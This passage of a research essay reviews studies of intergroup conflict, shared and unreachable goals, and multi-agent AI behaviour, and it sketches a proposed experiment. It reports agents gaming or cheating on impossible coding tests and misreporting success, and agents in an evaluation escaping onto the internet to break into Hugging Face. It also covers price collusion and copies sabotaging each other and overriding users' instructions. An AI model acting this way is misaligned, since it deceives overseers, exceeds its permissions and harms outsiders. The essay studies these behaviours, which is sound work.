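| Groups cooperated | Failed | 11.7 | 9.0 | 2.7 |
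| No dealings | Succeeded | 12.8 | 9.9 | 2.9 |
| No dealings | Failed | 12.1 | 10.4 | 1.7 |
| Groups competed | Succeeded | 16.5 | 10.3 | 6.2 |
| Groups competed | Failed | 16.9 | 19.4 | −2.5 |

Former competitors that succeeded ended up liking each other nearly as much as groups that had never competed. Only former competitors that failed liked each other less than before. The difference between these two kinds of group is large compared with the variation between sessions, which had a standard deviation of about one point.

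Each student also named the three people in the room they would most like as friends. A student who ignored the colours would have picked about 1.7 of them from the other group. Former competitors picked about 0.25 before the joint tasks. After success they picked 1.25, much like everyone else, and after failure 0.22. So the friendship choices show that failure prevented any improvement, but only the liking ratings show that it made things worse. (There was hardly any room for the friendship choices to fall further.)

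Worchel calls all this "hostility", which is a little strong. The midpoint of the scale is 16, so the competitors began close to indifference and ended in mild dislike. The paper's abstract also overstates the finding that failure brought formerly cooperating groups closer together than success did. These groups chose more friends from the other group after failing than after succeeding (1.44 against 1.22), but their liking for each other improved by the same amount either way.

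### Why failure might divide former rivals

Worchel suggests that people who fail look for someone to blame. In his account, groups that have been competing already think badly of each other, so each can easily blame the other, while groups on good terms turn to each other for comfort. Failing together did not significantly lower students' ratings of their own groups, which fits this explanation. But Worchel reports no questions about whose fault the failure was, and he offers the explanation as speculation.

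Another explanation relies on common identity. Worchel, Axsom and colleagues (1978), in *Determinants of the Effect of Intergroup Cooperation on Intergroup Attraction*, expected cooperation to help to the extent that it erased the old group identities. They repeated the two stages, this time with groups that had either competed or depended on each other. Some pairs of groups wore different uniforms and others wore similar ones. Working together again made the groups like each other more, except when former competitors failed. Groups in different uniforms also liked each other less after working together than groups in similar uniforms did.

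The uniforms are relevant to AI agents because an agent that reads a group name beside every message is in much the same position as a student looking at a room full of uniforms. The 1978 result suggests that a shared goal works less well while the labels stay visible. It doesn't show whether failure itself keeps people aware of the old groups, as Worchel and colleagues reason, or whether people blame the other group and so remember which group they belong to.

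In 1980, Worchel and Norvell tested the role of blame more directly by having some groups work in conditions that could explain a failure. When these groups failed, it did not do the same damage to relations between the former competitors. This is the most useful Worchel result for anyone who wants to use an unreachable goal, because a goal can be unreachable for reasons unrelated to either group.

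Success also matters when people have not competed before. Blanchard and colleagues found in 1975 that white men who worked in racially mixed teams liked their teammates better when the team succeeded than when it failed. This fits the simpler idea that people come to like whoever was with them when things went well. The Red and Blue groups with no earlier dealings showed a small difference in the same direction, improving by 2.9 points after success and 1.7 after failure.

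Only one of these experiments had people hand out anything of value, which tests favouritism rather than liking. In Stephan and Kennedy (1977), *The Effects of Cooperation and Competition on Ingroup-Outgroup Bias*, pairs played a game in which the partners either cooperated or competed, and either succeeded or failed. Each person then divided points worth money among themselves, their partner and two other people. Partners who had cooperated and failed showed more bias against the outsiders than partners who had cooperated and succeeded. This is another sign that failure can leave people less even-handed than success, though the experiment doesn't replicate Worchel, because the two who failed together were members of one group.

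The 1978 experiment repeated the central result of the first one, but Worchel led both, and the first had only 17 sessions with former competitors. Later research on contact between groups found that effects tend to be smaller when researchers register their plans in advance, and the same could happen here. The direction of the result is believable, since rivals who fail together have an obvious group to blame, but estimating the size of the effect requires a modern replication.

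### New labels and old grudges

The Red and Blue groups with no earlier dealings most closely match agents that have labels but no history. After failing together, these groups still liked each other more than before, and the improvement was more than half as large as after success. An unreached goal may therefore reduce the label effect, but the same experiment suggests that it worsens the history effect, at least when the groups hear that they have failed and have nothing else to blame.

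Every session included the joint tasks, so the encouraging improvement may have come from spending half an hour in the same room, as contact theory would predict, rather than from wanting the same prize.

The order of successes and failures may also matter. Worchel suggests that hostile groups might withstand a later failure if they first succeed together often enough to become friendly, and that the failure might even bring them closer. He didn't test this, but the boys at Robbers Cave had already restored the water and paid for a film together when their first pull on the truck failed, and they pulled again.

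### Failing twice and striving for years

The students heard two verdicts within about half an hour of joint work, and then the experiment ended. They never had to decide whether to continue after many failures or work on a task with no final verdict. Research on unattainable goals covers longer periods, but it mostly concerns individuals.

Fernando and colleagues found in 2018 that thinking about a utopia made people more critical of their existing society and more willing to help change it, partly because they compared the two. A goal that nobody expects to reach can apparently motivate people. But the researchers measured people's engagement with their own society, not their feelings about a rival group, and two factions may well have different utopias.

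In research on goal disengagement, Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues found that people who can let go of unattainable goals and take up new ones tend to report greater well-being. Giving up a shared goal may be good for each member of a group, but it would end whatever cooperation the goal had supported.

These findings are compatible if people's response to an unreachable goal depends on whether partial progress is valuable. A society can become somewhat fairer without ever becoming ideal, so working towards a utopia can still do some good. Someone who has missed the only chance at a particular career gains little by continuing to pursue it. This explanation would fit the archive game, where cooperation on an unreachable goal also depended on the value of partial progress, but neither line of research tested the explanation on groups.

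### Do agents notice that a task is impossible?

A language-model agent given an impossible task can keep trying, give up, report the obstacle or cheat. Its response determines how long an unreachable goal can hold a population together.

Many agents don't notice when a goal is unreachable. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) collected tasks that three strong models had all solved, identified the software tools that every successful attempt had used, and removed them. This produced 1,036 tasks. Human checkers reviewed a sample and confirmed that about 94% were impossible. The researchers told the agents to judge first whether a task was feasible and to stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 carried on anyway in 23.5% of cases, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 54.6% and the smallest Qwen3.5 model in 73.9%.

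Long tasks made this much worse. On customer-service tasks with many steps, DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on in 99.1% of the impossible cases. Joint projects between groups of agents would probably resemble these tasks more than a single request, so agents may often believe an impossible goal is reachable even if no one deceives them.

When one agent planned and another executed the plan, the average rate of continuing with an impossible goal fell from 54.6% to 17.5%. The nine models average about 49% when working alone, so the 54.6% figure probably covers only some of them. The planner and the executor weren't rivals, but the result suggests that agents who examine each other's plans may recognize an impossible goal sooner.

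### Cheating and reporting

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) examines what agents do when the obstacle is easy to see. The researchers altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. An agent could pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass counted as cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of realistic software tasks and 54% of another, although its prompt told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test.

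When agents could submit several times and were told which tests had failed, the average cheating rate across models on the second set rose from 33% to 38%. Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a human had a larger effect on GPT-5, cutting its rate from 54% to 9%. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Those models are now old. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar test on seven newer ones, with 20 small programming tasks and 120 attempts per model:

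| Model | Cheated | Cheating attempts in which it clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 attempts. When the other models cheated, they had nearly always recognised the conflict too, since their reasoning mentioned it in 97% of those attempts. Kimi usually broke the rule and admitted it, while Gemini never gave the user a clear explanation.

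The models' earlier answers did not reliably predict their behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas. If agents are asked how they would treat another group after a failure, their answers will therefore probably differ from what they do.

Much of the cheating came from an ambiguous instruction. The prompt told agents to follow the specification, but also said the task counted as accepted when all the tests passed. Ozer and Nti added a sentence that gave the specification priority and said that reporting a conflict was acceptable. None of the seven models cheated in the 280 attempts that followed. Strict wording doesn't always work so well. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated on more than half of the harder tasks despite a strict prompt.

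A history of failure also seems to increase cheating. Among the three models that cheated in the registered part of the experiment, telling the agent that it had repeatedly failed and been criticized raised cheating from 68% to 86%, while threatening it with shutdown had no effect. Ozer and Nti made this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs to be replicated. The history was also only a sentence in the prompt.

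Newer models may behave better. OpenAI tested whether agents given difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond the target they were allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in testing doesn't establish reliability in other settings. On ordinary programming and agent benchmarks, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that cheating generally increased with each release until Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 reversed the trend.

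The difficulty of the task probably matters, not just the model. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of tests by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when the prompt warned against it. So a perfect score on 20 small tasks doesn't show that a model would behave equally well on a long project.

The consequences can extend beyond the task. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation reached the public internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to raise their scores. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes the agents' tasks as impossible as configured, and notes that they looked for workarounds when they could have reported the problem. An operator who gives agents an unreachable goal to reduce conflict between them could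 harm somebody else.

### From one agent to two groups

None of these tests on impossible tasks divided agents into rival groups, so they can't show whether agents blame the other group after a joint failure. The agents studied by Ozer and Nti did find fault, usually with the test or the specification, and one of the two really was wrong. Similarly, some groups in Worchel and Norvell's experiment could blame their surroundings. If a shared task has a visible defect, agents may blame that instead of the other group.

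In Chen's experiments on sharing points, agents responded mainly to how others had behaved. A log of failures in which both groups did their part would therefore probably create little bias. A log in which the other group withheld its contribution would probably create much more, even if the project succeeded. People may react differently, since Worchel's students liked their former competitors less after hearing only that their joint work had failed. Testing this would take four histories, one for each combination of success or failure with fair or unfair conduct.

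Worchel's successful groups hadn't met any actual standard, but they became friendlier because they believed they had. Agents that cheat together on an unreachable goal and then read in their logs that the task succeeded might become friendlier too. This would be a poor way to reduce conflict, because the operator would have a false result and the agents might learn to cheat together.

When agents recognise that a goal is impossible and report this honestly, they give the operator a reason to withdraw it, and withdrawing it ends their joint work. Operators should usually want this, but it means that impossible goals become a less dependable way to hold groups together as models get better at recognising them.

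### Which unreachable goals the evidence counts against

Worchel's results count most clearly against using a goal that is impossible but that the groups believe they can reach. Former rivals liked each other less after hearing that they had failed at such a goal. The evidence mildly favours such a goal when the groups have only labels and no quarrel, or when they can blame circumstances for the failure. All of this evidence comes from people who were told they had failed.

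No one has run such a test with a goal that everyone knows is impossible. Wrosch's work suggests that people are often better off abandoning a goal like that, and the better-behaved language models tend to report the obstacle and stop. Both results suggest that groups would stop working together before they had reduced the bias between them much, though neither is directly about that bias.

When a goal is possible only after the agents' time runs out, its effect depends largely on whether they are ever told they have failed. Agents that miss a deadline and read that they have failed are in much the same position as Worchel's students, but agents that stop halfway through a ten-year catalogue, with every shelf so far in order, may have no failure to blame on anyone. Almost every run of the 25-agent Exclusion game ended short of the goal, but its factions formed while the agents were still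 trying, so the game doesn't show how agents react to being told they failed.

The evidence doesn't cover endless goals. Groups that pursue one never definitively fail, and their steady progress is more like the series of tasks at Robbers Cave than the failures Worchel studied. That progress also makes the third premise hard to test, because if the groups become friendlier, the cause may be the smaller goals they reach along the way rather than the endless goal itself.

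## Whether uniting AI agents sets them against outsiders

A shared goal that ends a conflict between two groups of agents may also set them against a common outsider. Sherif united the rival boys at his first camp by having them compete against another team, and the students in Gaertner and colleagues' one-group condition also had an opposing group of six. For AI agents, the outsiders could be other agents or the people they work for. An operator might reasonably prefer agents that quarrel with each other to agents that are united against people.

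Unreachable goals may add to this risk, since failing together left partners in Stephan and Kennedy's experiment more biased against outsiders than succeeding did.

The objection depends on four claims:

1. Working towards a shared goal makes agents act as one group.
2. Humans, or agents that don't have the goal, are outside that group.
3. The group treats these outsiders worse than its own members.
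4. The outsiders end up worse off than if the agents had stayed divided.

The last claim is easy to overlook. If two feuding groups already treat people badly, uniting them might change nothing for those people.

### Points for agents and points for humans

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, adapted Tajfel's payment sheets for 64 language-model agents. In one version, they randomly split the agents into two equal groups. In the other, all 64 agents formed one group, and the researchers told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans. (No humans actually took part.)

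Each agent divided points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns. Column 7 was neutral, and lower columns favoured the agent's own group. When both recipients came from the same group, the average choice stayed close to 7. The three sheets differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained:

| Outsider's loss per point gained | Other group is agents | Other group is human | Other group is human, but agents believe otherwise |
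|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.02 to 6.53 |
| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 | 2.88 to 6.38 |
| Half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 | 2.22 to 6.16 |

Agents clearly favoured their own group over another group of agents. On the one-for-one sheet, the column nearest their average choice gives the insider 15 points and the outsider 9. The bias grew over the run. It disappeared when the agents believed the other group was human.

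The last column covers runs in which the researchers planted a false belief that the other side was not human. The bias returned on all three sheets, and its size depended on how they planted the belief. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents can become biased against humans when they are uncertain whom they are dealing with. That conclusion goes a little beyond these results, since a planted false belief is stronger than ordinary doubt.

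The title is also somewhat misleading, because an agent that mistakes a person for a rival agent is treating them as a rival, which is different from being against humans. The person still loses the points, though, and agents that deal with others only through text will often be unable to tell whether they are dealing with a person or another agent.

These agents were even-handed towards humans when they knew they were dealing with humans. They may have learned a norm of treating people fairly, as Wang and colleagues suggest, or they may have taken the word "human" as a sign that someone was testing their fairness. Soffer and colleagues' models were less even-handed. On average, across several groupings that included AI against human, they followed their own side more. Neither experiment gave the agents a common goal, so neither shows what uniting them would do.

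### A taste for machine-written text

Agents can also put people at a disadvantage without knowing who is human. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had language models choose between text written by humans and by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, including descriptions of products and scientific papers. The models mostly preferred the machine-written text. Laurito and colleagues warn that if such models make hiring or purchasing decisions, they could push human workers out of the market.

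This preference may not be favouritism towards a group. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of the same experiment, found that models shared the preference but had no detectable extra preference for their own writing. A liking for a certain style explains that result better than loyalty to one's own model does, but loyalty to AI in general would produce much the same pattern.

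Models with no common project have the preference too, so a shared goal wouldn't create it. But if united agents choose partners and proposals by reading them, they could gradually stop working with people without being hostile to them.

### The Hugging Face collective

The agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 had separate tasks, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from Redwood Research and the testing organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

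The agents' common goal came from tasks they could not complete. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task needed a way to fool the automated scorer, and a general method would help all such agents.

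This is the closest real case of agents pursuing a shared goal without reaching it. The goal kept hundreds of agents working together for days, although METR found that they had no general method by July 13, when its investigation period ended. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

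The agents divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or "collective". Some abandoned their own tasks, and others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs but would give the rest useful information. This supports the claim that a common goal can make agents act as one group, even without being told to.

Shared interest seems to explain more of this than loyalty does. METR used an AI system to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The system found interest in the scorer in 97 of them, but a wish to help peers or the collective in only 21. The labels could overlap, and METR did not check them carefully. Some of the volunteers believed their own runs were already lost, so they may have sacrificed little. OpenAI thinks the habit of collaborating came from training agents to work in teams.

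The collective harmed outsiders. Agents often recognised that the intrusion was outside their task, but one carried on, reasoning "task [was] impossible, peers doing it". METR found no agent that alerted a human, and only a few that considered it.

There is much less evidence that the agents were hostile to people. They often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but rarely about hiding from humans. Some refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner for access because it would have meant manipulating a real person. Although it made little difference to Hugging Face, the agents seem to have seen the company as a possible source of information rather than an enemy.

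It is harder to say whether outsiders were worse off because the agents had united. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have given them an excuse more than a motive. But METR concludes that together the agents achieved things that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Unity can make agents more dangerous by making them more capable, regardless of how it affects their attitudes.

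The incident didn't begin with rival factions, so it can't show what happens when a shared goal ends a feud. The collective also wasn't fully united. Agents overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause and occasionally impersonated one another by mistake.

### When peace between agents is bad for everyone else

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes conflict from collusion. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though cooperation would benefit them. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate when other people need them to compete or act independently. Communication, trust and a willingness to compromise can end a conflict, but they also make collusion easier.

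Suppose two groups of agents sell an item that costs them 10 points, and a customer would pay up to 16. If the groups keep undercutting each other, the price falls to about 10 and the customer gains nearly 6 points. If they agree to charge 15, they share 5 points and the customer gains only 1. The price war is a factional conflict, so a shared goal that ended it would look like a success if we measured only how the agents treated each other.

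Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching public listings. So agents can collude without a common goal in the prompt or any sense of being one group, and keeping them divided doesn't guarantee that they won't.

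In a second experiment by Anthropic, three copies of the same model came into conflict. Each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began locking each other out and sabotaging each other's work. Most runs with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled, while 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

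Some truces were what an operator would want. The agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to resolve the contradictory instructions. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents held a contest to decide which language performed best, and the losers dropped their users' instructions. Somebody's instructions had to give way, since they were incompatible, but the agents settled whose without asking. (One also looked for a contest that would seem neutral but favour its own language.)

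Reducing conflict may therefore increase collusion, particularly if developers do it by training agents to go along with their peers. Anderson writes that competitive training, by contrast, may make agents harder to exploit but also more aggressive and more attached to their own goals. When Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began lying to and threatening rivals in a simulated business, and it also formed illegal cartels. The cartels suggest that conflict and collusion don't always trade off, since making agents more competitive can increase both.

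OpenAI faces a similar choice after the Hugging Face incident. It is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. That should make it harder for a collective to recruit them, but an agent that distrusts its peers too readily may also reject an honest offer of a truce.

A shared goal probably adds more to the risk of collusion when its benefits come at outsiders' expense. Restoring the water at Robbers Cave helped both groups of boys and harmed nobody. Two groups of agents that share the goal of maximising revenue, however, have a direct reason to overcharge customers. If their revenue target is also unreachable, they will still have that reason however much they earn.

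### Attachment without hostility

In a 1999 article subtitled "Ingroup Love or Outgroup Hate?", the psychologist Marilynn Brewer argued that people can be attached to their own group without disliking outsiders, and that much discrimination comes from favoring insiders. She thought other conditions, such as a perceived threat, help turn attachment into hostility. Her argument is the standard reply to the idea that uniting a group turns it against others. If she is right, a shared goal could unite agents without making them hostile to outsiders.

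The evidence from AI agents partly supports this. Lee's agents withheld compliments from outsiders but did not criticise them more. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the bias was smallest on the sheet where outsiders lost the most for each point an insider gained. An agent that wanted to hurt outsiders should have shown the most bias there. Even on that sheet, though, the outsider lost 5 points so that the insider could gain 4 in the column nearest the agents' average choice.

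Brewer's distinction is more useful for explaining motives than for protecting outsiders. When supply is fixed, giving insiders more leaves less for everyone else. The pricing agents didn't need to dislike customers to overcharge them, and the Hugging Face collective did its damage without much sign of hatred.

A more practical reply is that humans can share the goal too. If agents and people need each other to reach it, Sherif's reasoning applies to both, and they could also share a common identity. Wang and colleagues found that agents were even-handed towards partners they knew to be human, which suggests that agents should also know which of their partners are human. If the goal is one that agents can never finish, people would have to remain necessary throughout, for example by approving each stage, and be able to call the project off.

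Including humans in the goal is not enough if the agents later adopt a different goal. In the cybersecurity evaluation, hundreds of agents looked for a route other than the one their instructions allowed. The instructions and software around the agents still matter a great deal. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software.

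## What an adequate test would need

A direct test would give some rival groups of agents a shared goal and compare how the groups treat each other. Experiments on agent societies have misled researchers in several ways, and a test of shared goals could mislead them in all the same ways.

### Knowing how the story ends

Robbers Cave is a famous experiment, so a language model that recognises a copy of it might make peace only because its training data describes the boys in the original doing so.

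Researchers have debated this problem using a simpler experiment, the naming game, in which pairs of agents repeatedly pick a name from a list and gain points if they match. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), whole populations settled on one name, although each agent saw only its own past rounds. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg objected that the agents might be repeating descriptions of such games from their training data. They described the rules to 14 models and asked each one ten times what the setup resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and correctly gave the best move after a match. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that renaming the choices would hide the game's structure, though a completely new game might.

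*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) is the response from the naming game researchers. They asked several models whether the game had one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. A model that believes this should keep the first name that works, so different pairs would settle on different names. Small committed minorities could also overturn an established name, which is hard to explain if the agents are following a script that ends in agreement. The researchers add that recognising a game doesn't prove that a model recites its result.

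Flint Ashery and colleagues chose the naming game partly because no one can learn from the literature which name should win. That is a good defence of their game, but it doesn't help much here, because anyone who has read about Robbers Cave knows that the groups are supposed to make peace.

Recognizing an experiment can greatly change how a model behaves. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* describes a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which scripted peers all give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. The model gpt-oss-120B never followed them when the prompt presented the task as routine. When the prompt named the experiment, it followed them 83% of the time, sometimes after stating the right answer. But a model can also know a famous result without reproducing it. Naming the experiment made no difference to two Llama models, and it didn't make gpt-oss-120B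 show the sunk-cost effect, an equally well-known tendency to continue a bad project because of what one has already spent.

A better check than asking the model is to change the experiment so that the famous result no longer makes sense. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. People tend to reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, rejecting an offer earned 40 points, so a sensible player would reject anything lower. Only one of twelve models used 40 as its cutoff. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which looks like it copied the human habit even though doing so lost points. Qwen3-8B's failure didn't look like recitation, since it accepted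 every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40.

Chen used reversed histories to study group bias. The equivalent for shared goals would be a history in which the other group sabotages the joint work. An agent reciting Robbers Cave should still make peace, but one responding to what it sees should not.

Another control is a model that can't have been trained on accounts of the experiment. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on text from before 1931. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page also lists a modern counterpart with the same architecture and training compute. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model with an earlier cutoff. Neither historical model was trained on Sherif's or Tajfel's work, but both were presumably trained on older stories about enemies who join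 forces. Testing them could rule out recitation of the experiment, but not the influence of ideas about teamwork absorbed in training. They may also be too weak to manage a long joint task.

### Prompts that give the answer away

Zhou, Huang and colleagues audited 576 simulation studies from 350 papers for the 2026 revision of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025). The name stands for six conditions: agents should have varied profiles, really interact, remember what happened, receive minimal steering and be unaware of the hypothesis, and researchers should compare the results with real human data. At least 91% of the studies failed one or more conditions, and only 14 met all six. When six recent models were shown the studies' instructions, they worked out the purpose 65% of the time. They also judged that about half of the prompts pushed agents towards the expected result, though they agreed only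 moderately with human judges on this.

The researchers also repeated five experiments with the flaws removed. In one about fake news, the original prompt had told the agents to show confirmation bias. Without that sentence, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. In another, agents had seemed to prefer "balanced" friendships, in which the enemy of a friend is an enemy. The share of balanced relationships fell from 61% to 34% when agents had to work out who liked whom from conversation. But an experiment on how social networks grow still gave much the same pattern after the corrections.

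The best reply is in the paper itself, which says that its principles don't apply to studies of machine collectives for their own sake. The hypothesis about shared goals calls for such a study, so it doesn't matter if the agents lack human backgrounds or behave unlike people. It would still be a problem if the prompt steered the agents or they recognised the experiment. Agents at work won't be taking part in a textbook experiment, so a peace that depends on recognising one may not carry over to them. A fair prompt should therefore state the goal without mentioning rivalry, reconciliation or team spirit.

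Even neutral details can have large effects. Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order in which two actions were listed cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A test should vary the order of options and the wording across societies, with each version making up the same share of societies in every condition.

### The same conduct from different causes

Two groups may start sharing fairly because they need each other, because they feel like one group, or because they copy fair behaviour. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) argues that researchers too often treat a pattern of behaviour as proof of one cause.

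In their experiment, 12 agents played 20 rounds in groups of four. Each agent could put up to 10 points into a pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. They added or removed three features: discussion, a choice of partners based on reputation, and private questions about what others contribute and what an agent ought to contribute. Each agent's answers went into its next prompt.

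Just asking agents about their expectations raised average contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 points, depending on the model. It also obscured the effect of discussion. For GPT-4o-mini, discussion raised contributions by 2.33 points without the questions but by 0.96 points with them, and the smaller increase was not statistically reliable. Similarly, in a test of shared goals, asking agents whether they feel like one team could create the common identity that the question is meant to measure.

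Unlike a person, a language-model agent can be copied. The researcher can question the copy and then delete it, so the original never sees the question.

The cause of fair conduct matters because it determines what will happen when the goal is withdrawn or new agents arrive. While conditions stay the same, an operator can reasonably ignore it. Muralidharan and colleagues replaced four of the agents with less cooperative ones and found that discussion helped the population recover better than the other features did. They caution that an agent's reported expectations aren't direct evidence of what goes on inside the model. A researcher therefore has to identify the cause by adding and removing possible causes, rather than relying on what agents report.

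### Agents that decline to take part

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, how often gpt-oss-120B refused to divide points between groups depended on the prompt. Naming the experiment raised refusals from 14% to 24% when the groups were named after Klee and Kandinsky, but lowered them from 19% to 10% when the groups were invented and assigned by a coin flip. Adding one sentence that gave the model a personality brought the rate below 5% in every version.

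Excluding refusals can therefore mislead. Suppose 24% of agents refuse to divide 10 points between their own group and another, and the rest give their own group 2 points more than the other. The average gap across all agents would be 1.5 points if the refusers would have split the points evenly, but 3.9 if they would have given everything to their own group. A shared goal could seem to reduce favouritism only because it made the fairest agents more willing to answer.

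The author proposes treating refusal as a finding. That works for harmful actions, since an agent that refuses to raid another group has kept the peace. For allocations, a test should report refusals separately and calculate the result under both extreme assumptions about what the refusing agents would have chosen. Someone also has to read the failed replies, because the study's software first counted refusals as formatting errors when it didn't recognise curly apostrophes.

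### A sketch of the experiment

Nobody has run the experiment described here. It is a sketch, and a pilot study would probably change some of the details.

Each society has eight language-model agents in two groups of four with arbitrary names. They begin with a hostile history of ten rounds in which the groups compete, keep points from each other and sometimes destroy each other's points. The researcher scripts this history so that every society starts with the same conflict. Abdurahman and colleagues have already used a similar method, planting threats in agents' memories. The researcher then checks that the history has produced hostility, because some models barely reproduce favouritism, and without hostility there would be nothing for a shared goal to reduce.

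For the next ten rounds, agents from the two groups sort archive documents in mixed pairs. They exchange the same number of messages and earn the same points in every condition, so that contact and pay don't differ along with the goal:

| Condition | What the agents read |
|---|---|
| No goal | Sort the documents, with no purpose given |
| Separate goals | Each group completes its own catalogue |
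| Reachable shared goal | Both groups complete one catalogue, which needs knowledge from each and takes ten rounds |
| Endless shared goal | Both groups maintain one catalogue as new documents arrive, with a running count of their progress |
| Impossible shared goal | Both groups look for a letter that everyone knows burned years ago |
| Common name only | No goal, but all eight agents belong to one named company |

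In each condition, agents see group labels in half of the societies. Agents keep their individual names in all of them, because hiding those too would remove most of the old conflict before the goal could affect it. A useful seventh condition would give agents an impossible goal that they believe they can reach, then tell them they failed, since Worchel's students were in that position.

The researcher measures favouritism with Chen's costly task, and clustering by using the AMI score to compare the agents' choice of partners with their labels. To measure harm, the researcher lets each agent give up 1 point to destroy 3 of another agent's, and records how much more it does this to outsiders than to its own group. Some models in Bin Tareaf's experiments used a similar option, but others never did, so the pilot should check that agents use this one.

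Copies of the agents take these tests before the researcher introduces the goal, halfway through the rounds with the goal, in the last of those rounds, and five rounds after the researcher withdraws it. The halfway test matters most for the reachable goal, because it comes before success can have any effect.

### How many societies

Suppose that the researcher wants to detect a difference of 1 point in favouritism between two conditions. If the averages of different societies vary with a standard deviation *σ*, and *d* is the difference, each condition needs about

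*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *d*²

societies. The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *σ* = 1.2 and *d* = 1, the result is 2 × 7.84 × 1.44 = 22.6, or 23 societies. (A more exact calculation for small samples gives 24.)

The figure of 1.2 is an estimate based on Chen. GPT-4.1 mini's history effect had a 95% interval of 2.95 to 4.59 across eight societies, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.0. Other intervals imply values from about 0.4 to 1.5. None of those societies had a shared goal, so the pilot should measure the variation again.

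The test should count its 23 societies rather than the 184 agents in them, because agents in a society read about each other's actions, and one stingy decision early on can affect all eight. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends counting whatever the experimenter independently starts afresh, which here is the society. A researcher who counted agents might stop after three societies, since those contain 24 agents. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, in which a correlation of *ρ* between members reduces the effective sample by a factor of 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1), where *n* is now the number of members. With eight agents and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 4.5, so the 184 agents carry about as much information as 41 independent ones.

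Six conditions, each with labels shown or hidden, make 12 combinations. At 23 societies per combination, that is 276 societies for each model. Some questions need more. Comparing five conditions with the no-goal condition, with a correction for making five comparisons, takes about 34 societies in each condition. Finding out whether a goal's effect differs by 1 point depending on whether labels are visible takes about 46. A claim that an impossible goal has no effect needs a separate test, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. If there really is no effect, about 25 societies per condition would usually be enough to show that any effect is smaller than 1 point.

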